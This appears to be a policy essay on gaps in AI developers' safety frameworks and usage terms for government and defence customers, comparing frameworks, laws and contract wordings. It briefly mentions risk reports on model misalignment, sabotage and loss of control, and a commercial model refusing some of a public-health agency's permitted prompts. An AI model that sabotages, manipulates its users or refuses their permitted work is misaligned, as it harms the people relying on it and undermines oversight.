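Anthropic also lists developments that would undermine its conclusions, including credible evidence that a major government where Claude is in use lets any language model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Maven, which helps officers choose targets, might fit that description if officers rely on it enough, but Anthropic does not specify how much reliance would count.

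Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) already included a government pathway, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) keeps it under the name "Undermining decisions within major governments". The August report raised the overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

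The August report's choice of threats adds nothing on misuse by a government. Mowshowitz lists its subjects as autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. The chapter on misalignment has no heading for Claude Gov and gives about a page to all models other than Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the chapter's risk calculation covers only those two models.

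### Models for selected customers

It is unclear whether the word "publicly" covers a release to chosen organisations, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first released the model in April 2026 to selected defenders of computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) explain in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the company considered the model too good at exploiting software flaws for wider access.

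Anthropic published a risk assessment of Mythos Preview anyway, and said that some outside reviewers would see the redacted passages. The August report also covers Model 2, which the company does not plan to release. Anthropic therefore does more than the narrowest reading of its policy requires. But the Mythos assessment covered the risk of a model manipulating the organisation that uses it, and did not address the risk of an organisation using the model to break into a newspaper's servers.

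DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that the National Security Agency also had access to the newer Mythos 5, but that parts of the agency had lost it by late June. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. An assessment of a government deployment should therefore identify the customer's configuration and safeguards as well as the model.

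According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. The pause is a sensible precaution against public misuse. But if government agencies kept getting new models during such a pause, they would have the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about, and a rule for "publicly deployed" models might not apply to any of those models.

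### The same test for six other developers

The table compares Anthropic's policy with frameworks that six other developers published in 2025. Developers often revise these documents, so anyone judging a sale should repeat the test on the version in force when the parties sign the contract.

| Framework | Is a model sold only to an agency in scope? | Threshold closest to the harm | Can safeguards differ for trusted customers? |
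|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unclear, though Anthropic has reported on one | Automated research that disrupts the balance of power | Yes, through exemptions from classifiers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, if it is a frontier model for outside use | Cyberattacks | Yes, limiting access to trusted users can itself be a safeguard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Probably | Harmful manipulation | Depends on the developer's case for safety |
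| Meta, February 2025 | Probably | Cyberattacks, including large-scale fraud | Depends on the assessed risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Probably | Cyberattacks | Yes, and government agencies are an example of a trusted party |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Only for Microsoft's own models | Cyberattacks | Yes, through limited releases to trusted users |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Only for Amazon's own models | Cyberattacks and automated AI research | Depends on which safeguards Amazon judges adequate |

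None of the six frameworks treats a paying government as a threat actor, which matches METR's survey. The internal reviews they describe cover models and safeguards, so Anthropic's clause on contracts is unusual, though limited. The companies differ less on redactions because California law now sets common grounds for them.

Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is the closest match for any of the mechanisms in this field. It covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. That could include a ministry's use of a model to invent hundreds of citizens and sway an election, but it would not include quietly joining up phone and tax records. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in 2025 and left it mainly to its usage policies and misuse investigations.

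xAI's framework is the clearest example of the assumption behind many of these texts. It suggests that the company might offer a future model's full abilities only to trusted parties, such as partners and government agencies. This makes sense if the danger is a terrorist with a chatbot. If the danger is the agency, the restriction gives the strongest model to the customer best placed to abuse it.

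The entries for Microsoft and Amazon matter because both companies also sell other developers' models through their clouds. When an agency uses Claude on Amazon's government service, Amazon's framework doesn't cover the model, so Anthropic's has to, even though Anthropic is further from the customer.

A good grade from researchers would not show that a safety framework covers government customers. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria mostly concern how well a company identifies, measures and controls the risks it has chosen, so a company could improve its score considerably without adding government customers to those risks.

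Coggins and colleagues (2025) come closer to the problem in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices*, which examines what OpenAI's framework requires, encourages and merely allows. They found that it calls for evaluating only a small minority of AI risks and lets the chief executive deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities. Reading frameworks the same way for the ministry's contract would show that most neither require nor forbid anything.

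### What the law adds

The frameworks that California's SB 53 requires must address "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

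The definition then excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion does not cover state police, foreign governments or unlawful federal activity, and it limits one defined term rather than exempting companies that sell to the federal government from the whole law. The main definition is a bigger obstacle to covering power concentration. The ministry that exposes three sources kills nobody and destroys no property, so its conduct would fall outside the definition even without the exclusion.

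SB 53 helps with scope because it generally defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, even if the public can't use it. A new frontier model sold only to an agency would therefore probably need a transparency report. A lightly retrained version such as Claude Gov might not, because the duty covers only new or substantially modified models.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Anthropic does not use California's definition in its own policy and handles the legal duties in separate compliance documents, which are also worth checking.

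New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds a duty to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but it too focuses mainly on mass casualties and billion-dollar damage.

The European Union's AI Act covers some of the harms that the American laws miss, but it excludes many of the customers most likely to cause them. It does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company runs them. It does cover ordinary policing, and it bans some police uses, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them. For the interior ministry looking for the journalists' sources, much may therefore depend on how it describes the search. The Act applies if officers are searching as part of a criminal inquiry, but if the ministry can present the search as purely a matter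 of national security, it has a strong argument that the Act doesn't apply.

The exclusion refers to AI systems, while the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose AI apply to the underlying model. A developer that sells a model to the public therefore still has those duties if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether they apply to a version built only for an army.

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix lists democratic processes and concentration of power among the things to consider. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter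 on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory could consider power concentration and decide that its model poses no such systemic risk, and the public may see only a summary of its reasoning.

### Where "unmodeled" is accurate

"Unmodeled" accurately describes government misuse in the ministry example, where the customer is lawful and the model does what officials ask. None of the seven frameworks has a threshold for how much a model reduces the labour needed for surveillance, selective prosecution or replacing reluctant officials, and none requires a developer to test a custom government model for those uses.

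Critics overstate the gap when they apply the word to states in general. Developers have treated states as potential thieves and hackers for years, and Anthropic says the misusers its investigators have caught include suspected state-sponsored groups. Power concentration also gets some coverage. Anthropic's row on automated research includes shifts of power within a country, Google DeepMind tracks manipulation, and the Code of Practice mentions the subject by name to its signatories.

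A company could reasonably reply that rules about customers belong in its usage policy, but this is a good answer only if no exemption has removed the relevant rule. At a minimum, Anthropic could close the gap in scope by replacing "publicly deployed" with SB 53's test of whether a third party can use the model. It could then report the misuse results for Claude Gov under a separate heading.

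## Why safety frameworks say little about powerful customers

Developers may have left government customers out of their safety frameworks for a defensible reason, such as the difficulty of measuring the risk, or for one that doesn't justify the omission, such as fear of losing a contract. Five explanations are plausible: the industry's criteria for choosing risks, the measurement problem, deference to governments, commercial and political dependence, and a division of labour that leaves customers to the usage policy. All five could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

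### The industry's criteria for including a risk

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes frameworks as especially valuable for risks that meet four criteria: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. Its publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

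Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds beyond existing tools. One of the Forum's examples is AI that lets unskilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. Compared with what states can already do, a state seems to gain little from AI. Meta looks for "net new" outcomes, and state surveillance may not count as one because secret police were reading people's letters long before AI. But the right comparison depends on the customer, since AI adds more to an elected leader's power than to an established dictatorship's.

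A developer could also argue that a ministry would simply use another company's model. This argument has some merit, since much of the work doesn't need the best models. However, the Forum itself warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. If each of five successive models cuts the number of analysts a ministry needs by a third, no model looks dramatically different from the one before, but the ministry goes from 100 analysts to 13.

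Severity is harder to establish. The Forum has in mind severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and exposing three journalists' sources falls far short of that. The loss of free elections in a large country would harm many people, but that harm is hard to count in deaths or dollars. The Forum also quotes a broader definition from FEMA, the US emergency agency, which includes extraordinary disruption that severely affects "government functions".

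Government misuse is a more credible risk than some that frameworks already cover. The Forum asks for a credible pathway to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely, and Anthropic has already caught state-linked users building surveillance systems with its models. Anthropic's February risk report also compares threat models with history, giving lower priority to attacks that have been rare or not very damaging, unless AI is likely to change the pattern. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the best-known chemical attack by a private group, killed 14 people. Soviet records show about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. On this record, there is no reason to rank abusive states below terrorists, although a language model could much more directly help a state compile a dossier than carry out a purge.

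The last feature covers harms that are instantaneous "or potentially irreversible", typically with little warning. A surveillance system takes months to build, so outsiders have some time to notice it, at least if it isn't on a classified network. But the damage may be very hard to undo, because the government has weakened the courts and voters who could reverse it.

The Forum adds that governments in different jurisdictions generally acknowledge the risks in frameworks, while views of other AI risks may depend on culture. It presents this as an observation, not a fifth test, but it may explain better than the four features why frameworks say little about powerful customers. All governments object to terrorists having nerve gas, but a government that keeps files on dissidents describes this as policing. If a risk needs governments' agreement to enter a framework, the governments that cause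 it can keep it out by refusing to acknowledge it.

The criteria therefore allow a developer to leave out government misuse but don't require it. There is some evidence that severity determines which risks are included. Anthropic's August risk report left cyberattacks out of its core threat models, although the Forum lists them as an area of emerging consensus. Mowshowitz said he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them anyway. Because the severity test also excludes cyberattacks, it isn't just a way to protect governments. But Anthropic treats a disrupted balance of power as a potential catastrophe when automated research causes it, so it can't consistently dismiss a similar outcome as too mild when a customer causes it.

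Anthropic also argues that focusing on a few risks produces better safeguards than spreading its staff over many. This is a good reason for a short list, as long as outsiders can see what the company considered and rejected. Anthropic's April policy required risk reports to state the criteria for choosing threat models, but not to name the threats that did not meet them.

### Measuring a model and judging a customer

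A capability test gives the same result whoever buys the model. A model that summarises case files well will do so for a tax office and for a secret police force. The two differ in what they may do with the summaries and who can stop them. If this explains why safety frameworks say little about powerful customers, we would expect developers to avoid every threshold that depends on how customers use a model.

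Ease of measurement affects what developers track. Anthropic's July policy names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields where fast automated research could upset the balance of power. For now the company tests only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess".

But the same table is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one of its rows applies to AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Testing the model alone cannot establish either condition, because both depend on how it is deployed. In Anthropic's misuse report, investigators also roughly judge how much AI helped an abuser by looking at the speed, scale and depth of what the person could do with it. This method would work as well for a ministry as for a hacker.

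Standard risk management, as used in other industries, begins by defining a system's purpose, its likely users and the setting in which they will use it, including political factors, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The paper also warns that emerging AI safety practices often depart from these established methods.

The measurement problem is a good reason not to publish a precise threshold yet, but it doesn't justify leaving out the threat model, which only has to describe who might misuse the model and how.

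### Deference to governments

Developers may also assume that a government, or at least a democratic one, is a legitimate user. That would explain why their documents mostly present states as regulators, partners or victims, and as attackers only when they are hostile. One of Anthropic's policy pages calls governments "the only actors who can set industry-wide rules with the force of law". Its February risk report suggests that faster AI development might reduce risk by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian regimes. The legal framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 does not include abuse by the state that would enforce it among its priorities, which are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those three worse.

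A respectable argument for this deference is that voters choose a government and courts can overrule it, whereas nobody elected the developer. A developer that decided which ministries were behaving lawfully could be mistaken or self-interested, and one that could veto government policy would itself have a worrying amount of power.

However, a developer can include abuse by officials in its threat model without accusing anyone in particular. Anthropic's July policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, internal controls be strong enough to bind every employee, including the chief executive. That precaution applies to whoever holds the job, and a developer could take the same precaution against whoever runs a ministry. Deference is a good reason for a company not to rule on whether a government is legitimate, but it doesn't justify assuming that no official will ever abuse a model.

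### Money and political pressure

A government can hurt a developer by cancelling contracts, delaying permits for data centres, refusing export licences or opening investigations. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk also showed the company's rivals what could happen to them in a dispute with the government. If dependence on government explains why safety frameworks say little about powerful customers, the companies with the most to lose should say the least, and the gap should have appeared as defence sales grew.

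Defence contracts can't easily explain why safety frameworks omit the risk of government customers using AI to concentrate power. The omission dates from Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks, published in late 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use and Anthropic had yet to announce any exceptions for government agencies. Magic, a coding start-up in METR's survey with far less at stake in Washington than Google or Microsoft, doesn't list this threat either. Anthropic's July 2026 framework still lacks the threat model, although the Pentagon had already excluded the company and it had less government business left to protect.

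Dependence better explains why the gap has lasted. Anthropic's revision notes show that it responds to new concerns. In March 2025 it added the threshold for state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it clarified two passages after readers pointed out problems. But none of the notes, which run to May 2026, mentions abuse by a government customer, even though Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract during that period.

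*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the broader accusation that AI companies have replaced traditional safety methods with ill-defined ones of their own, which speeds up military adoption but lowers safety standards. The paper calls this "safety revisionism". It mainly addresses whether military AI meets established safety standards, not whether the military will abuse it. It therefore supports the idea that commercial interests influence how companies talk about safety, but not the specific claim that those interests kept this threat model out of safety frameworks.

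Anthropic concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". An internal email or a former employee's account showing that somebody dropped the subject to protect a contract would be much better evidence. Without that, dependence on these customers plausibly explains why the gap persists, but probably not why it arose. Dependence could never justify the gap, because a developer that relies on a customer too heavily to describe the danger it poses probably couldn't enforce a contract against it either.

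### Leaving it to the usage policy

Developers explain this as a division of labour between their frameworks and their other work. Anthropic's framework concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves "other concerns" to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI made a similar choice when it moved persuasion out of its framework. Some of the people most worried about coups also want some protections to sit outside frameworks. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers ban help with coups in their terms of service for government contracts and in their model specs, which describe how a model should behave.

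This is a good reason to keep most rules about customers in the usage policy, but it doesn't explain why the framework has to leave them out. Developers prohibit customers from making biological weapons and also test whether their models could help build such weapons. Anthropic's framework suggests detecting usage-policy violations quickly as one safeguard against them. The overlap is sensible because a developer can't tell from a ban alone how much damage a breach could do or how hard to look for one.

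The division also fails where a carve-out has removed the relevant rule or the developer can't enforce it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the developer keeps no record of what users asked or what the model answered. It concludes that companies are not well placed to police these deployments, and instead recommends better rules for how governments buy and use AI and stronger oversight by other branches of the state.

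That is a fair argument for giving legislatures and courts the main role. But Forethought also notes that legislatures often lack access and capacity, so they would need someone to tell them what a model can do. The developer can test this before the sale, even if it sees nothing afterwards.

A division of labour also needs somebody to check that no danger is left out. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* from February 2026 covers harm caused largely by a model's own actions and excludes threats that depend on deliberate harm by people. This limit is reasonable as long as another document covers those threats.

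### How banks and arms exporters screen state clients

Banks and arms exporters have assessed powerful clients for decades without anything like a capability threshold. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, has special rules for "politically exposed persons", people who hold or have held prominent public office. Before a bank accepts a minister from a foreign government as a client, it must find out where the minister's money came from and get approval from senior management. It must then monitor the account more closely than usual.

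The bank can apply the extra checks without deciding that the minister is corrupt. The Task Force describes the rules as preventive and warns against treating them as a sign that such clients are criminals. The checks apply because the office creates opportunities for abuse, which largely answers the worry that a company applying similar checks would be passing judgment on a government.

Arms exports work differently, because governments make the final decision. Under the European Union's common rules, member states must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression. Officials consider the buyer's human-rights record as well as the equipment. Since 2021, exporters of surveillance technology that is not on the EU's list of controlled goods must also tell the authorities if they learn from their own checks that a buyer intends to use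 it for internal repression. The authorities then decide whether the sale needs a licence. This duty arises from the customer's purpose, even if the product has crossed no technical threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic described a similar plan, an "enhanced due diligence process" for partners that needed changes to its standard safeguards. It would assess each partner's general trustworthiness and how beneficial the intended use was. The plan was non-binding and dealt mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, but it shows that the company thought it could assess customers as well as models. A developer using the same process to assess an interior ministry could ask which court approves the ministry's searches, who outside the ministry can read the logs, and what happened to the last official who reported an abuse.

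Screening can still fail when the client is valuable enough. In 2004 a US Senate investigation found that Riggs Bank in Washington had ignored signs of corruption in accounts for Equatorial Guinea's government, its officials and their families, who together were the bank's largest client. The rules existed, but the people applying them had a strong incentive not to look closely. An AI developer with a large defence contract might have the same incentive.

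The comparison is also weaker for a developer's home government. Banks must always apply the extra checks to foreign officials, but to domestic ones only when the relationship seems riskier. Export licences cover sales abroad, so an arms maker doesn't need one to supply its own country's army. A bank that turns away a foreign minister can also cite a legal duty, whereas an AI developer that refuses its own government can usually cite only its policy and its contract. These industries therefore show that a company can assess a state client without a capability threshold, but not that it can safely refuse the government that regulates it.

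## Writing usage terms for defence and intelligence customers

A developer should write its contract carefully if it may one day have nothing else to cite. Drafting usually starts from the general usage policy, which bans much of the everyday work of soldiers and spies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits customers from using Claude to design weapons, track people without their consent, manage a battlefield or break into computer systems. No army could accept all of these bans, so the developer has to decide which to lift, for whom, on whose judgment and on what conditions, and whether to publish the exceptions.

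### Which bans to lift

A carve-out can keep the general bans and list a few permitted uses, or it can drop the general bans and list a few forbidden ones. The choice matters most for uses that nobody foresaw, which stay banned under the first approach but are allowed under the second.

Anthropic began with a list of permitted uses. In June 2024 it allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence campaigns and warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. It kept all its other bans, including those on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

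By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was much looser, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits over its exclusion. The policy now allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as analysis, but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as it always had.

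In autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic, which had offered one exception to its usage terms less than two years earlier, agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not those two bans, and the talks eventually broke down.

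The two bans address only some of the ways a government could weaken domestic checks. They might stop an agency from searching a whole population's records, but not from investigating 400 opposition politicians or flooding the internet with posts from invented citizens. Anthropic's general policy covers both. It forbids customers to use Claude to suggest whom to investigate or charge, to mislead people about how widely others hold a view, or to discourage voting through deception or intimidation. A contract that replaced the general policy with the two bans would drop all these rules.

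A careful drafter would therefore lift bans one at a time and restate in the contract those that protect elections, courts and the press. This should interfere little with a defence customer's work. An army needs help with weapons and an intelligence agency needs to collect information, but neither has a legitimate reason to suppress voter turnout at home. Some armies run covert influence campaigns abroad, so the ban on fake personas might have to cover only those aimed at domestic audiences.

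### Whose judgment, and on what conditions

Anthropic's current policy lets the company tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if "in Anthropic's judgment" the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. Considering the customer's mission makes sense, because a public-health agency and an army need different things. But Anthropic has a financial interest in the sales it is judging, and the clause doesn't define "adequate" or require anyone outside the company to agree.

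The exception also has to match the behaviour of the model the customer receives, because a customer that has negotiated permission for a task will reasonably expect the model to do it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, but the government's lawyers later brought it up repeatedly in court.

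The 2024 carve-out was limited to low-risk models and came with a promise to evaluate Anthropic's partnerships regularly. A drafter could go further by adding an expiry date, so that the exception lapses unless both sides renew it.

The contract should also say whether it or the general policy prevails if the two conflict, because otherwise each side will cite the document it prefers. OpenAI's Pentagon contract, for example, permits "all lawful purposes", while OpenAI (2026) wrote in a reply to the human-rights group Amnesty International that its bans on helping with war crimes, torture and mass domestic surveillance apply to "users and deployments of OpenAI services".

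Armies have good reasons to hide what they do with a model, but publishing a list of what they have agreed not to do reveals much less. It also helps people find mistakes. OpenAI published the main clauses of its Pentagon agreement on 28 February 2026. Critics quickly objected that the agreement could still allow domestic surveillance, and two days later the company announced an amendment. Anthropic announced its first carve-out itself, but much of what the public knows about the looser terms of January 2026 came out in court.

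### The "all lawful uses" clause

An "all lawful uses" clause makes the law the only limit on how a customer can use the AI. A customer that breaks the law still breaches the contract, but the developer can no longer object to a dangerous use if it is legal.

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, made this clause standard policy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) reports that the requirement hardly matters in practice for unclassified work.

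The memorandum also requires access to the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. Together, the two requirements could make a contract much broader over time. A developer might accept "any lawful use" of a model that makes too many mistakes to run a surveillance programme, and a year later the same terms would cover a model accurate enough to run one. A clause that reopened the terms whenever a new model crossed a capability threshold would help, though the Pentagon would probably see it as another delay.

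The wording varies between contracts. It is "all lawful purposes" in OpenAI's, reportedly "any lawful government purpose" in Google's, and "lawful operational use" in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement. It is unclear whether the differences have any legal effect, but a "government purpose" sounds broader than a military one and could include domestic policing.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announces three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language on the same page is narrower. It prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and it limits high-stakes decisions only where existing rules require a person's approval.

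For intelligence work, the contract requires the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment (which protects against unreasonable searches), two statutes, the department's own directives and Executive Order 12333 on intelligence activities. It also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of "U.S. persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents).

The government can easily change some of these rules. A president can rewrite an executive order, and the department can rewrite its own policies. Hegseth's memorandum had already set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes can't loosen it.

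In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) questioned whether a contract can hold a customer to the law as it stood on a fixed date. The published clauses give limited support to OpenAI's case that its contract does so. They give an exact date for only one rule, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Elsewhere they refer to "applicable law", which would ordinarily mean the law at the time of use. An unpublished clause may settle the matter. If none does, adding a sentence that fixes the date for every rule would make OpenAI's case much stronger.

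The amendment of 2 March dealt with purchased data. The original clause covered only "private information", which would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new language bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of U.S. persons, including with commercially acquired data. This is an improvement because it may prohibit something the law allows. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

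OpenAI argues that its safeguards go well beyond the contract. It runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of its own filters and has security-cleared staff working with the department. According to Digital Today, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security partnerships, said these arrangements matter more than contract clauses.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The February contract has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document to Biddle. The section with that heading in the later version is also entirely blacked out. The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" is equally hard to settle. OpenAI told Biddle that the phrase came from a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the February document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation, and the Pentagon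 now says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

In July 2026 OpenAI published broader principles for national-security work, which it says apply to its existing Pentagon partnership (*OpenAI's Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, 2026).

In its principles, OpenAI opposes mass surveillance by governments of people within their jurisdiction, retaliation against people who exercise their rights, and the use of AI to circumvent elections or oversight. The principles come closer to a ban on power concentration than any other defence terms these developers have made public. But OpenAI announced no matching change to the contract, so the principles may not bind the Pentagon.

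### Google, xAI and Meta

Google has not published its April 2026 contract, so the public has to rely on press reports. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* attributes the phrase "any lawful government purpose" to the news site The Information. Particle.news' summary of the coverage, *Google Strikes Pentagon Deal To Run Gemini on Classified Networks*, adds that the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but that Google can't veto lawful operational decisions.

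Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. If these reports are accurate, Google has told the Pentagon what it expects but has little power to enforce it.

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, and Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) mentions no further limits.

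The Deccan Herald reported that Meta's exception for Llama covers contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta also made exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. China had reportedly already used Llama for military purposes in breach of the licence, according to TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model*.

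| Developer and date | Stated limits | Who interprets them | What happens if the law changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, among others | The Pentagon day to day, since Anthropic can't see how it uses the model | The two bans stay the same |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | No deliberate surveillance of U.S. persons; no independent control of weapons where existing rules require a human | The Pentagon first, though OpenAI runs its own filters and can end the contract over a breach | OpenAI says the old standards still apply, but the published clauses don't clearly establish this |
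| Google, April 2026 (reported) | No domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without human oversight | The Pentagon, since Google has no veto over lawful decisions | Unknown |
| xAI, February 2026 (reported) | None known beyond the law | The Pentagon | The permitted uses change with the law |
| Meta, November 2024 | Military ban lifted for US and allied security agencies | In practice the customer, which runs the model itself | Unknown |

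### Three tasks under three wordings

Suppose a defence ministry wants to use a model to profile 200,000 citizens from location data it has bought, summarise intercepted calls between foreign officers, and let a drone choose and attack people without a human decision. Assume the law allows the ministry to buy the data and intercept the calls, and no statute requires a person to approve each attack. The ministry's policy, however, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* quotes from existing Pentagon policy.

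The developer is considering three wordings. The first is a fixed ban on mass surveillance of citizens and attacks without a human decision, even where they are legal. The second bans only the surveillance and weapons uses that law or ministry policy forbade on the day of signing. The third permits "all lawful uses".

| Task | Fixed ban | Ban that refers to existing law | "All lawful uses" |
|---|---|---|---|
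| Profile citizens from purchased data | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summarise foreign intercepts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attack people without a human decision | Forbidden | Depends on the meaning of "appropriate" | Depends on the ministry's current policy |

At signing, the ban that refers to existing law adds almost no restriction to "all lawful uses". The policy on human judgment may not forbid the drone attacks either. OpenAI's July principles use similar language and say that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action".

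The wordings differ in effect when the rules get looser. If the ministry scraps its policy a year later, "all lawful uses" immediately permits the drone attacks, while a ban tied to the old policy still restricts them as before. If parliament instead prohibits the purchase of location data, the ministry has to stop under all three wordings, because no contract can authorise it to break the law.

The fixed ban doesn't interfere with summarising foreign intercepts, which is much closer to an intelligence agency's ordinary work. This suggests that narrow fixed bans would restrict such a customer less than you might expect from the argument over them. They would be more restrictive for an army that expects to rely on autonomous weapons.

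### Where the wording fails

A fixed ban works only if its terms are well defined. An agency looking for three journalists' sources might search the records of 100,000 people and produce three names. An official could call this a targeted search because it produced only three names, and a critic could call it mass surveillance because it covered 100,000 people. The contract could avoid this dispute by forbidding searches of the records of anyone who is not already a suspect in an authorised investigation.

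Terms that depend on intention are also risky. OpenAI's amendment forbids "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, but as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out, the US government has argued for years that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally, while watching foreigners. EFF also asked what "unconstrained" monitoring means, and according to whom. A single internal rule might count as a constraint. A drafter can avoid both problems by describing what the customer may not do with the model, such as searching intercepted messages for a citizen's name without a court order.

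Many limits protect only one country's people. Anthropic's ban covers Americans, and OpenAI's covers "U.S. persons and nationals", so a foreign correspondent working in Washington on a visa may have no protection under either. The same wording would be useless in a contract with another government, because that government's own citizens would be the most likely victims. OpenAI's principles are better worded, covering a government's own population and "other people within its jurisdiction".

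Contractors create another gap. The Pentagon's proposed clause extended its permission to contractors and subcontractors, but the limits on a permission can cover fewer parties than the permission itself. If only the department has promised not to profile citizens, a subcontractor might do it and hand over the results. Procurement lawyers address this with "flow-down" clauses, which require each contractor to impose the same terms on the next. Excluding an agency by name has a similar weakness. If a contract excludes the National Security Agency but doesn't forbid work on its behalf, another office could run a search and give the agency the results.

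### The customer's case for uniform terms

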